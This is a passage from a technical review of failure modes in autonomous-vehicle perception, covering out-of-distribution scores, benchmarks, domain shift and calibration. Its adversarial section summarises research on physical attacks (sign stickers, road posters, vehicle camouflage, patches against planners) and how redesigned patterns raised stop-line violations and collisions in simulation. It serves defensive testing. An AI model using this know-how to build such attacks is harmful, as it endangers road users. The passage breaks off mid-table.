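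A second possibility is that the detector draws a candidate box but scores it as background, or gives every class a confidence below the threshold. The tracker's input then omits the object, but the box remains in the detector's raw output. Engineers can see this only if the car records candidates before discarding them.

The detector may also assign the object the wrong class. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence. The log looks normal, except that the class may change from frame to frame. The planner will probably still brake, but if a kangaroo is labeled "person", the prediction stage may expect it to move at walking pace.

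Hu's *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* describes a way to separate these cases automatically. The method compares detections with reference objects from human labels, other sensors or other vehicles. It scores each match by multiplying the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their classes. Suppose a box overlaps a real truck by 0.8. If the box is labelled "car", which has a similarity of 0.9 to "truck", the match is 0.72 and the truck counts as 28% missed. If it is labelled "boat", the similarity is zero, so the truck counts as fully missed and the boat as a false detection. If the detector reports nothing, the truck counts as fully missed but there is no false detection. The comparison depends on accurate references, and another sensor can be wrong too.

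### Scores for unfamiliarity

Several scores can flag an object as unfamiliar without naming it. The simplest use the network's raw class scores, called logits. Let z_c be the logit for class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and the unfamiliarity score is

s = 1 − max_c p_c

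A low top probability can reveal an unfamiliar object if the network spreads its probability over several classes when it sees something new. Often it doesn't, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 give the first class a probability of 0.995, and so do logits of 3, −3 and −3, although the second set is much weaker evidence for every class.

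The energy score keeps that information:

E = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

It is about −10 for the first set and −3 for the second. Higher energy means a less familiar object.

Feature distance looks further back in the network, usually at the layer before the class scores. Let h be the list of feature values there, μ_c their average for class c in the training data, and S_c their covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

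D = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

With a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. If the feature averages 5 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 gives a score of ((11 − 5) / 2)² = 9. A detector can calculate a score for each box, and a segmentation network can do so for each pixel.

### Measuring how well a score works

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar object scores higher than a random familiar one. For example, if two unfamiliar objects, a tyre and a kangaroo, score 0.9 and 0.6, and four familiar objects score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are eight pairs to compare. The tyre scores higher than all four familiar objects and the kangaroo scores higher than three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

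The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of familiar objects that the system flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only two unfamiliar objects, the system has to catch both, so the threshold is 0.6. At that threshold, it also flags the familiar object at 0.7. That is one of the four familiar objects, so FPR95 is 25%.

Even at a low false-positive rate, many of the flagged pixels can be false alarms, because unfamiliar objects are rare. RoadObstacle21, one of the datasets below, has about 3 obstacle pixels for every 1,000 ordinary road pixels. At an FPR95 of 1%, about 23% of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle, compared with about 81% at an FPR95 of 0.07%. Blum and colleagues therefore rank methods by average precision, which accounts for the imbalance, and also report FPR95.

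### Obstacles on the road

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues recorded 112 stereo video sequences of streets with objects placed on the road for *Lost and Found* (2016), and labelled 2,104 frames. The 37 kinds of obstacle include pallets and balls. The recordings come from the Stuttgart area, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

Pinggera and colleagues tested a method that uses no neural network. It compares the two stereo images patch by patch and checks whether each patch fits a road surface better than an upright one. It detected obstacles 5 centimetres high at 20 metres with few false alarms. At that distance, such an obstacle is about 6 pixels tall in their camera and 3 in the front camera of nuScenes. A car travelling at 35 mph needs the full 20 metres to stop under hard braking, so even this result leaves no room for a tracker to confirm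 the object first.

Fishyscapes adds labels for the whole scene to part of Lost and Found and removes the sequences with children and bicycles, which are familiar classes. A second part, Fishyscapes Static, pastes animals, furniture and other objects into 1,000 test images based on Cityscapes, a dataset of European streets. The first baselines used an Xception backbone, not a ResNet. On the real images, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 44.8% and an average precision of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

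*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two test sets meant to add variety. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle, and methods are scored only on the road area. Its images include night, snow and several road surfaces. The test labels are private, which makes it harder to tune a method to them.

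RoadObstacle21 also makes it unnecessary to decide whether a rickshaw, for example, counts as a kind of car, because the planner has to avoid it either way.

The first three rows below are 2021 baselines that use WideResNet38, a residual network with unusually wide layers. The other rows come from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), which introduces the method in the last row.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21: average precision | FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: average precision | FPR95 |
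|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

The largest improvement among the baselines came from changing the training while keeping the same kind of backbone. The method, maximised entropy, retrains the network on everyday photographs of objects absent from Cityscapes and rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes on these objects. This lowered accuracy on ordinary segmentation by one percentage point. A ResNet-style backbone can therefore support a much better unfamiliarity score than its ordinary class probabilities provide.

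Pixel scores overstate how useful these results are to a planner, because large objects contribute most of the pixels. Chan and colleagues also counted separate obstacle regions. At a threshold that requires roughly half of a region to match, maximised entropy missed 177 of the 388 regions in RoadObstacle21 and reported 158 false ones. It partly flagged some of the missed regions, which might still be enough to make a car slow down.

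The 2026 figures are also less certain than the table suggests. Mu and colleagues use a large vision transformer, so their gains do not show what a ResNet could reach with the same training. Rankings also change between datasets. PixOOD leads their comparison on the real images in Fishyscapes, with an average precision of 93.6% against 77.8% for LARAD, but it scores only 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Fishyscapes to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which helps less with very small, isolated obstacles.

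Relying on layout also addresses the failure to notice familiar objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone is ordinary beside the road but a hazard in the lane, and a method that looks for unusual textures may ignore it in either place. Mu and colleagues created more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road. The textures stay familiar, so the network has to learn to detect that the objects are in the wrong position.

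Speed also limits these methods. On the graphics card that Chan and colleagues used, the softmax method took 1.2 seconds per image and the Mahalanobis distance took 64 seconds. A car at 35 mph travels more than 18 metres in 1.2 seconds. The segmentation network itself probably took up most of that time, and a smaller network or newer hardware would shorten it.

### What detectors miss in CODA

CODA tests object detection with bounding boxes rather than pixel labels. Li and colleagues selected its 1,500 scenes from driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, and the scenes contain 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Every object blocks or is about to block the car's possible path. More than 90% belong to classes that common driving datasets leave out, such as dogs, pushchairs and barriers, and the rest are unusual examples of familiar classes.

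The measure is average recall, which is recall averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits. For the full set of objects, any class label counts as correct. The table shows results for Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with two backbones.

| Training data | Backbone | Recall on its own test data | Familiar classes in CODA | All objects in CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
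| SODA10M | ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 27.2% | 8.3% |
| SODA10M | Swin-T | 52.9% | 30.4% | 8.2% |
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 41.4% | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| BDD100K | Swin-T | 43.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% |
| Waymo | ResNet-50 | 48.1% | 18.9% | 6.6% |
| Waymo | Swin-T | 49.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |

Swin-T found more of the unusual cars, cyclists and pedestrians than the ResNet, but it did not improve results on the full set. The missing classes matter more than the backbone here. Detectors trained on BDD100K did best overall, probably because that dataset has the longest list of labelled classes.

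RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50, had the highest average recall of any detector, at 12.8%. That average understates how often it detected something, because it includes strict requirements for how closely a box must fit the object. When 50% overlap was enough, RetinaNet found 23.2% of the objects. It also draws many more boxes than Cascade R-CNN, and limiting both to ten boxes per image nearly removed its advantage. A planner that received all the extra boxes would also have to handle the false ones.

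Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an "open-world" detector that can label objects "unknown". It uses additional labelled data to learn how the energy of known and unknown objects differs. Its recall was 8.3% for all objects and 3.4% for the unfamiliar classes. These results date from 2022, so they are a baseline for newer detectors, not an estimate of their performance.

### Another country, camera or simulator

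A detector can also fail on familiar kinds of objects when it is used in a different country. Cars, signs and road layouts vary between countries, and a foreign sign may not belong to any of the detector's classes. Differences in size can also cause errors in estimated distance. If a detector estimates distance from the size of a car, and the local cars are 10% smaller than those it was trained on, it will place a car 40 metres away at 44.4 metres, an error that exceeds every matching limit in nuScenes.

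CODA cannot isolate this effect because both the objects and the places were unusual, and either could have contributed to the drop of 12.5 to 29.2 percentage points in recall on familiar classes in the table above. A cleaner test would be to train a detector on the Boston scenes in nuScenes and run it on the scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Comparing it with a second detector, trained on the same number of Singapore scenes, would show how much of the loss comes from the change of city.

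Camera height has a simpler effect. On a flat road, the distance to an object is

d = f × H / v

where f is the focal length in pixels, H the height of the camera and v the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the object meets the road. With a focal length of 1,266 pixels and a camera 1.8 metres high, a car 30 metres away meets the road 76 pixels below the horizon. If the software still assumes a height of 1.5 metres, it calculates 25 metres. Correcting H fixes the formula, but a network that learned the relationship from images needs new training data or a correction to its geometry.

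Complete 3D detectors showed large losses in the tests described earlier. A detector moved to Waymo's camera layout scored 71% lower than one trained on that layout, and FCOS3D, trained only on daytime images, lost 78% of its score at night. Part of the loss at night comes from dark, noisy images, and part from headlights and reflections absent from the training images.

Unfamiliar places also disrupt the scores meant to flag unfamiliar objects. Learned embedding density, a more flexible method related to the Mahalanobis distance, reached an average precision of 61.7% on a filtered version of Lost and Found, whose camera setup matches Cityscapes. On RoadObstacle21, which has varied road surfaces, its average precision fell to 0.8%. Maximised entropy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the same two datasets, so harder images alone don't explain the drop. The density method apparently flagged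 the road itself as unfamiliar.

Blum and colleagues found that many false positives on unfamiliar streets occurred where the segmentation network had also mislabelled the ordinary scene. An alarm can therefore indicate a real error even when there is no obstacle. A car might reasonably slow down in such a place, but an engineer looking for obstacles should count those alarms separately.

A method that scores well on artificial images can also do poorly on real ones. The best density method in the Fishyscapes paper scored 62.1% on pasted objects and 4.3% on real ones, partly because the real objects were smaller. But when Blum and colleagues made the pasting more realistic in a later version of another test set, the score fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, which suggests that the method had partly been detecting signs of editing. Tests in simulation therefore need to be checked against at least a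 small set of real obstacles.

### Collecting rare cases

The most direct remedy is to find more unfamiliar objects, label them and retrain. The difficulty is finding them. Li and colleagues started with a million scenes from ONCE, a Chinese dataset, and used an automatic filter:

1. Remove the lidar points on the ground and group the rest into objects.
2. Project each group into the camera image and draw a box around it.
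3. Discard boxes that mostly cover what a segmentation network calls background, such as buildings or vegetation.
4. Discard boxes that match something an ordinary detector already recognises.

About 100,000 scenes remained. People checked these and kept 1,057, or roughly one in 95. A manufacturer could run the same filter on its cars and upload only the scenes that pass, which would reduce transmission and storage, but people would still have to check those scenes.

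The filter tends to discard objects that the existing networks misclassify with high confidence. For example, the third step removes a tyre if the segmentation network labels it "road", and the fourth step removes an overturned lorry if the detector labels it a car. Reviewing a random sample of the discarded scenes would show how often this happens.

In *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) search for unfamiliar objects without lidar. They use a segmentation network's own output to find suspicious regions, describe each region with features from a ResNet-152 and retrieve others with similar features. The method can therefore use one kangaroo to find others, but only if it flagged the first one as suspicious.

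One example of each class is not enough to train a detector. Li and colleagues trained two detectors designed for small datasets on one example of each CODA class, and the better one reached an average recall of 6.7%. Even with plenty of examples, the new classes do not cover objects that nobody has thought of.

### Describing objects in words

An open-vocabulary detector compares image features with the features of a written phrase, so an engineer can add "kangaroo" as a category without retraining the detector. It relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained on far more varied images than a driving dataset contains. Someone still has to think of the phrase, or use a general one such as "obstacle on the road".

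*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies CLIP without further training. On RoadAnomaly21, its method reached an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%, about the same as Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no retraining. On the real Fishyscapes images, its average precision was about 50 percentage points higher than Maskomaly's. With prompts for out-of-distribution objects, it reached 75.0%, still well below the 93.6% that Mu and colleagues list for PixOOD.

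Training with language can help too. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added it to an existing method, Mask2Anomaly, and raised its average precision on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 percentage points.

The main drawback is computing time. Mu and colleagues argue that methods which pass their results to a second large model are too slow for a car's computer. They also argue that language models do not represent where an object belongs, so a cone in the lane may look as normal as one beside it. Mu and colleagues are promoting an alternative, but an engineer can check their claim about speed by timing the complete system.

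### Marking space as filled

A car can avoid a kangaroo without identifying it. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which are filled. If the network also predicts the class of object in each cube, the planner can still use the filled cubes when the class is wrong.

The best support for detecting objects without classifying them comes from methods that measure depth. On the German part of CODA, the lidar filter described above found 44.9% of large objects and 23.8% of medium ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.7% for Faster R-CNN. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* also describes lidar as promising because it records shape in detail and copes with changing light. But removing the ground points can also remove low objects, such as tin cans and small branches.

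A camera-only occupancy network has no such measurement. It learns what occupied space looks like from its training scenes, so it may also fail on an unfamiliar shape, and its accuracy can collapse in snow, as TPVFormer's did. Small objects are also hard to represent. Dividing a space 102.4 metres long, 102.4 metres wide and 6.4 metres high into 0.4-metre cubes produces about a million cubes, yet a tyre lying flat fills only half the height of one. Cubes of 0.1 metres would represent the tyre better, but there would be 64 times as many.

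The planner also can infer little about an object's movement from the space it fills. It can stop for a kangaroo standing still in the road, but it needs a velocity to predict whether one beside the road will jump out.

To test whether an occupancy network works without classes, an engineer can train it on data with every bicycle scene removed, then measure what share of the space occupied by bicycles it still marks as filled. Comparing the result with that of a network trained on the same number of scenes, including some with bicycles, shows how much the first network's performance depends on having seen the object before.

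## Testing against deliberate manipulation

An altered road sign, unlike fog or a loose tyre, can be designed to defeat a particular detector. An attacker can try many patterns on a computer and print the most harmful one, so a detector that copes well with random damage may still fail. Tests for deliberate manipulation therefore search for the most harmful alteration, and engineers then have to find out whether it changes what the car does.

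### The worst change within a limit

Most research on adversarial examples studies one narrow problem, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The attacker starts with an image x that the network correctly labels y, and adds a change δ that must stay below a limit ε:

δ\* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

L is the error that training is meant to reduce by adjusting the weights, and argmax gives the δ that makes L largest. The size ‖δ‖ can be, for example, the largest change to any pixel value. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the image.

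Researchers then report the share of test images that the network gets wrong after the change. This share can be too low because the search for a change may stop before it finds the worst one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be weaker than first reported.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker does not and often designs the pattern on a substitute network, hoping it also works on the target. If a network seems to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the test is probably faulty, since a white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and use the black-box attack.

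The limit ε is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, yet the shift is hard to see. A sticker on a sign is easy to see but changes only a small part of the image.

### Why small changes can have large effects

Suppose a network calculated a class score as a simple weighted sum of the pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

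ε × Σ |wᵢ|

The rise in the score grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 2 of the 255 brightness steps (0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1), the score rises by about 12, which is enough to reverse most classifications.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically move the score by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than the designed change. A test of a designed pattern therefore needs a random pattern of the same size as a control, to show whether the design or just the presence of a sticker caused the error.

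A ResNet behaves much like a simple weighted sum for small changes to its input, because its ReLUs are straight lines on either side of zero. Other image networks do too, and this explanation does not depend on the shortcuts in a residual block.

### What people have altered

An attacker on the street usually cannot directly change the pixel values in a car's camera images, so they have to alter something the camera sees or the camera itself.

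| Manipulation | What it changes | Errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | The surface of a sign | A missed or false sign |
| Patch or printed clothing | Part of a vehicle or person | A missed vehicle or pedestrian |
| Camouflage | The paint on a whole vehicle | A missed vehicle, from several angles |
| Road poster or false markings | The road surface | A phantom vehicle, or a wrong lane position |
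| Projected light | Light reaching the camera or scene | A missed traffic light or a wrong colour |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | The camera's stabiliser or signal | A blurred or distorted image |

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* surveys 53 papers on such attacks and defences against them. Only about a quarter of the work tested the effect on a whole driving system, and for camera object detection the share was 7.4%. Studies of lane detection were among those that did. Researchers tested altered road surfaces in simulation and on a real, partly automated car, and found that the surfaces could make a car leave its lane.

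### The stop-sign dispute

In the best-known study, released as a preprint in 2017 and in final form in 2018, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on real stop signs or covered real signs with posters that looked like faded signs. They photographed the signs from several distances and angles and filmed them from a moving car. Two classifiers often mislabeled the signs.

Both were classifiers, so neither had to find the sign in the scene. The researchers first cropped each image to the sign and shrank it to 32×32 pixels.

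In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied to the preprint by running two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both found every altered sign in the still images and, in the videos, detected altered signs about as well as normal ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that accurate cropping removes most of the effects of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to find its own box, which is rarely exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. A YOLO detector also bases each prediction on an area of at least 64×64 pixels, which gives it more evidence of a stop sign than a 32×32 crop would.

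However, the stickers had been made for other networks. Lu and colleagues showed that they did not transfer to these two detectors but did not claim that detectors were immune, and a pattern designed for a detector might still work. In 2018, two research groups fooled detectors with printed signs. One used an extended version of the sticker method on YOLOv2, which missed the sign in about 63.5% of outdoor frames within 30 feet (9 metres). The other used a method called ShapeShifter on Faster R-CNN and succeeded at 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle.

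Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection, that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every detector. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions are missing a sign. A car has to handle these cases safely anyway, and if it can, it can probably handle a sign with stickers too. They also doubted that protecting a detector against tiny changes was worth making it worse at recognising ordinary signs.

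The objection is strong for stop signs, but it does not make the research pointless. People notice and report a fallen sign, while a subtle pattern may stay up for months. The objection also applies less well to pedestrians, because a car can use a map to handle a missing sign but not to locate a child in the road.

### Whole-vehicle tests

The dispute so far concerned what a detector reports. In a 2023 study, Wang, Luo and colleagues also examined whether the car stops. They tested three published methods of altering signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) against four detectors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with detections missing at the measured rates.

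The third column below averages the study's detection rates for an unaltered sign over the same nine distance ranges. This average does not appear in the study.

| Method and detector | Frames missed, altered sign | Frames missed, unaltered sign | Runs over the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
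| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the manipulations' apparent success came from distances at which YOLOv2 also missed unaltered signs. It missed every unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and the success rate includes those frames. The manipulations raised the miss rate by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The misses also came at distances where they did not affect the car. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake. To affect the car, later misses would have had to last long enough for the tracker to delete the sign while braking still mattered.

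An earlier simulation in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* gave a similar result. RP2 and SIB caused no violations at 10 to 30 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, but the car drove past the sign only at 10 mph. The tracker deleted a sign after 2 seconds without a detection. At 10 mph the car covers about 9 metres in that time, roughly the distance over which ShapeShifter worked best, but at 30 mph it covers 27 metres.

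### Attacks designed around the whole vehicle

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE to work in the range where a miss matters most, from where the detector would first see the sign to the last point where the car could stop. In that range, the average share of missed frames rose from 31% to 69%. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, over six combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

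The results varied widely around the average. With FTE and YOLOv5, the car crossed the line in every run at 35 mph, where the detector missed the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car could brake later, and the detector found the sign in nearly every frame between 10 and 15 metres. The car committed no violations at that speed until the researchers adjusted the pattern again, and then only in 10% of runs.

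The original results were also less reassuring for pedestrians, because a previously published T-shirt pattern caused collisions in 47% of runs on average without redesign. YOLOv3 missed the person in 76% to 91% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, the range in which a car travelling at 35 mph has to detect them. Redesigning the pattern raised the collision rate to 82%.

These tests have several limits. The car was simulated, and each combination of method, detector and speed had ten runs. With no violations in ten independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 26%. The detection rates came from the researchers' phone videos, recorded on sunny days. Most of the detectors were versions of YOLO, and the redesigned attacks used only YOLO, so the results do not show how a detector with a ResNet backbone would compare. All the attacks were white-box. Gentler braking also produced some violations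 with the original FTE pattern.

The zeros for YOLOv2 are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers reported no violations for it at 30 and 35 mph in their main results, but excluded it at those speeds from the later comparison, apparently because the car sometimes failed to stop even for an ordinary sign.

A tester can avoid several of these problems by reporting misses separately for each distance, always alongside the results for an unaltered object and one with a random pattern. The most runs are needed at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake.

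### Tests on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars from popular brands, model years 2023 and 2024. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers did not know which networks the cars used, so they designed their adversarial patterns on two substitutes, YOLOv5 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

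The tests covered 30 combinations of three methods, two substitute models and five car-sign pairs. Only two combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers reported that their patterns transferred to other networks 51.6% of the time on average. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One of the patterns was designed on the ResNet-50 detector, so a pattern designed on a public ResNet can sometimes fool a commercial system.

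The researchers suggest that memory explains many of the failed attacks. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from a car that remembers signs, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took this into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

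Memory can't fully explain these results, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns and the car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer from the substitute networks probably also mattered. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because a car needs to recognise a false sign only once to keep it in memory.

The car drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave it about 22 seconds to recognise the sign from 50 metres away. At 35 mph it would have had about 3 seconds, so the patterns might work more often at road speed. The researchers ran each combination only three times and checked the dashboard display rather than whether the car braked.

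### Posters and camouflage against overhead-map detectors

More recent work targets detectors that combine images from several cameras into an overhead map. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that look like road surface but make a detector report a vehicle. They inserted the posters, each 2 by 4 metres, into nuScenes images 7 to 10 metres from the car. The table gives the share of 2,000 attempts in which the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

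| Detector and backbone | Designed poster | Picture of a real vehicle | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 30.4% | 8.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 60.2% | 25.7% | 1.7% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 49.1% | 45.1% | 3.4% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 39.1% | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 44.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 37.3% | 20.9% | 1.5% |

The ResNet versions were fooled slightly more often, but the ranking depends on how close the phantom must be to the poster's centre to count. With a limit of half a metre, Swin-T did worse than ResNet-50 in both BEVDet and BEVFormer. The picture of a real vehicle fooled BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50 almost as often as the designed poster did, so an advertisement painted on the road might cause the same error by accident.

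These rates probably overstate the effect on a car. The test counted any box with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold that would let through many false objects on an ordinary drive. At 35 mph, a car also covers the distance from 10 to 7 metres in about four frames, the minimum that Apollo's tracker needs to create a track. In slow traffic the poster would stay in range for longer.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tried to hide a real vehicle instead. They designed a camouflage using the detector BEVFormer-base, printed it and covered a full-size Audi with it. Other detectors missed, on average, 51% of the detections they had made with normal paint. In simulation, a small patch had hardly any more effect than normal paint, probably because it covers too little of the car and is out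 of view from some angles.

Most of the other object detectors were smaller or modified versions of BEVFormer, so the result does not show that the camouflage would work against an unrelated design. A detection also counted as lost if its box overlapped the real car by less than half. A planner might still brake for a badly placed box, but the experiment did not include a planner.

### Attacks on end-to-end planners

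An attacker can target an end-to-end planner's path directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests printed patches on planners in NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores short plans on real recordings. For DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates paths by removing noise step by step, the share of plans that came too close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

On a single recorded drive, deliberate manipulation doubled DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random pattern left it unchanged. Against another planner, GTRS-AUG, the random pattern had a 100% "attack success rate" but caused no additional collisions, so that success rate is a poor measure of danger. The collision rates may also be based on very few scenes, since every collision rate reported for this drive is a multiple of one twelfth.

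*UniAda* (2026) adds the same faint pattern to every image instead of using a visible patch. The pattern increased the steering errors of three end-to-end systems by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method. Because the pattern changes the image itself, an attacker would apparently need access to the camera feed, and someone with that access would have easier ways to interfere with the car.

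*AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end planners in closed loop, where errors can build up. Its attacks blur images with sound, distort them with electromagnetic interference or add ghost objects to them.

### What the defences gain and cost

Adversarial training adds manipulated images to the training set. Wang, He and colleagues point out that a single fixed poster is easy to defend against by fine-tuning the detector on images that contain it. They therefore designed their method to produce many different posters, so a defence that works against one may not work against another.

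Training with noise can make a planner substantially less accurate on ordinary images. In the UniAD experiment described earlier, it cut the path error under attack by 0.71 metres but added 0.20 metres on clean images. With those figures, the planner trained with noise has the lower average error only if more than about 22% of its images are attacked. An engineer might still accept the larger error on clean images to prevent a rare crash, but would need evidence that the training prevents crashes and doesn't just reduce path error.

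A certified defence comes with a proof that, under stated conditions, no patch up to a given size can hide an object from the detector. One approach runs the detector on several copies of the image, each with a different area masked. If the mask in one copy covers the whole patch, the patch cannot affect the detections from that copy. The guarantee does not extend to camouflage over a whole vehicle.

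If a detector needs 64 milliseconds per set of images, processing ten copies of the set one after another takes 640 milliseconds, and a car at 35 mph travels 10 metres in that time. Accepting detections from any copy may also add false positives on clean images. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* lists no certified defence among those built for driving systems, and notes that the existing proofs covered small digital changes rather than objects on a road. An engineer considering a certified defence would have to measure its speed and its accuracy on clean images with the car's own detector.

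Checking detections against a map does not reduce the recogniser's accuracy, because the network stays the same. In the simulation with ShapeShifter at 10 mph, two versions of the driving system drove past the stop sign in every run. A third version, which also took stop sign locations from a map, stopped every time. However, the map has to be current, and it cannot help with temporary signs, people or vehicles.

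Other sensors can help detect attacks that use flat posters or paint. A flat poster has no height, so lidar should show that there is no vehicle above it, and paint does not change the shape that lidar measures. The survey describes one defence that compared lidar detections with those from a stereo camera. It still worked when the researchers attacked both sensors at once, but it could not keep up with the sensors' frame rate and required extra cameras. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Agreement between camera and lidar does not rule out an attack, since other researchers have built objects whose shape fools both at once.

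## Detecting failure while driving and responding to it

No set of tests covers every fog bank, loose tyre or altered sign, so a car also has to detect while driving that its recognition has become unreliable. The simplest signal is the confidence score the detector gives each box. It is useful only if boxes scored 90% are right about 90% of the time.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its detections that are correct. If a calibrated detector reports ten objects at 90% confidence, about nine of them should be real. If only seven are real, the detector appears overconfident by 20 percentage points, but ten detections are too few to be sure, since a calibrated detector would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

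The expected calibration error (ECE) groups detections by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |precision_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in group b and n is the total. If the detector also reports 30 objects at 60% confidence and 18 of them are real, the second group has no gap between confidence and precision, and ECE is 10/40 × 0.2 = 5%. For a classifier, ECE uses accuracy instead of precision.

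A low ECE does not make a detector safe. If this detector gave all 40 boxes a confidence of 62.5%, the share that are real, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would no longer separate real boxes from false ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point about classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* ECE also does not count objects that have no box, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated.

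### Why ResNets tend to be overconfident

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured the calibration of several image classifiers. The last column gives the result after temperature scaling, a simple correction explained below. CIFAR-100 is a benchmark of tiny images in 100 classes.

| Network | Images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
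| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
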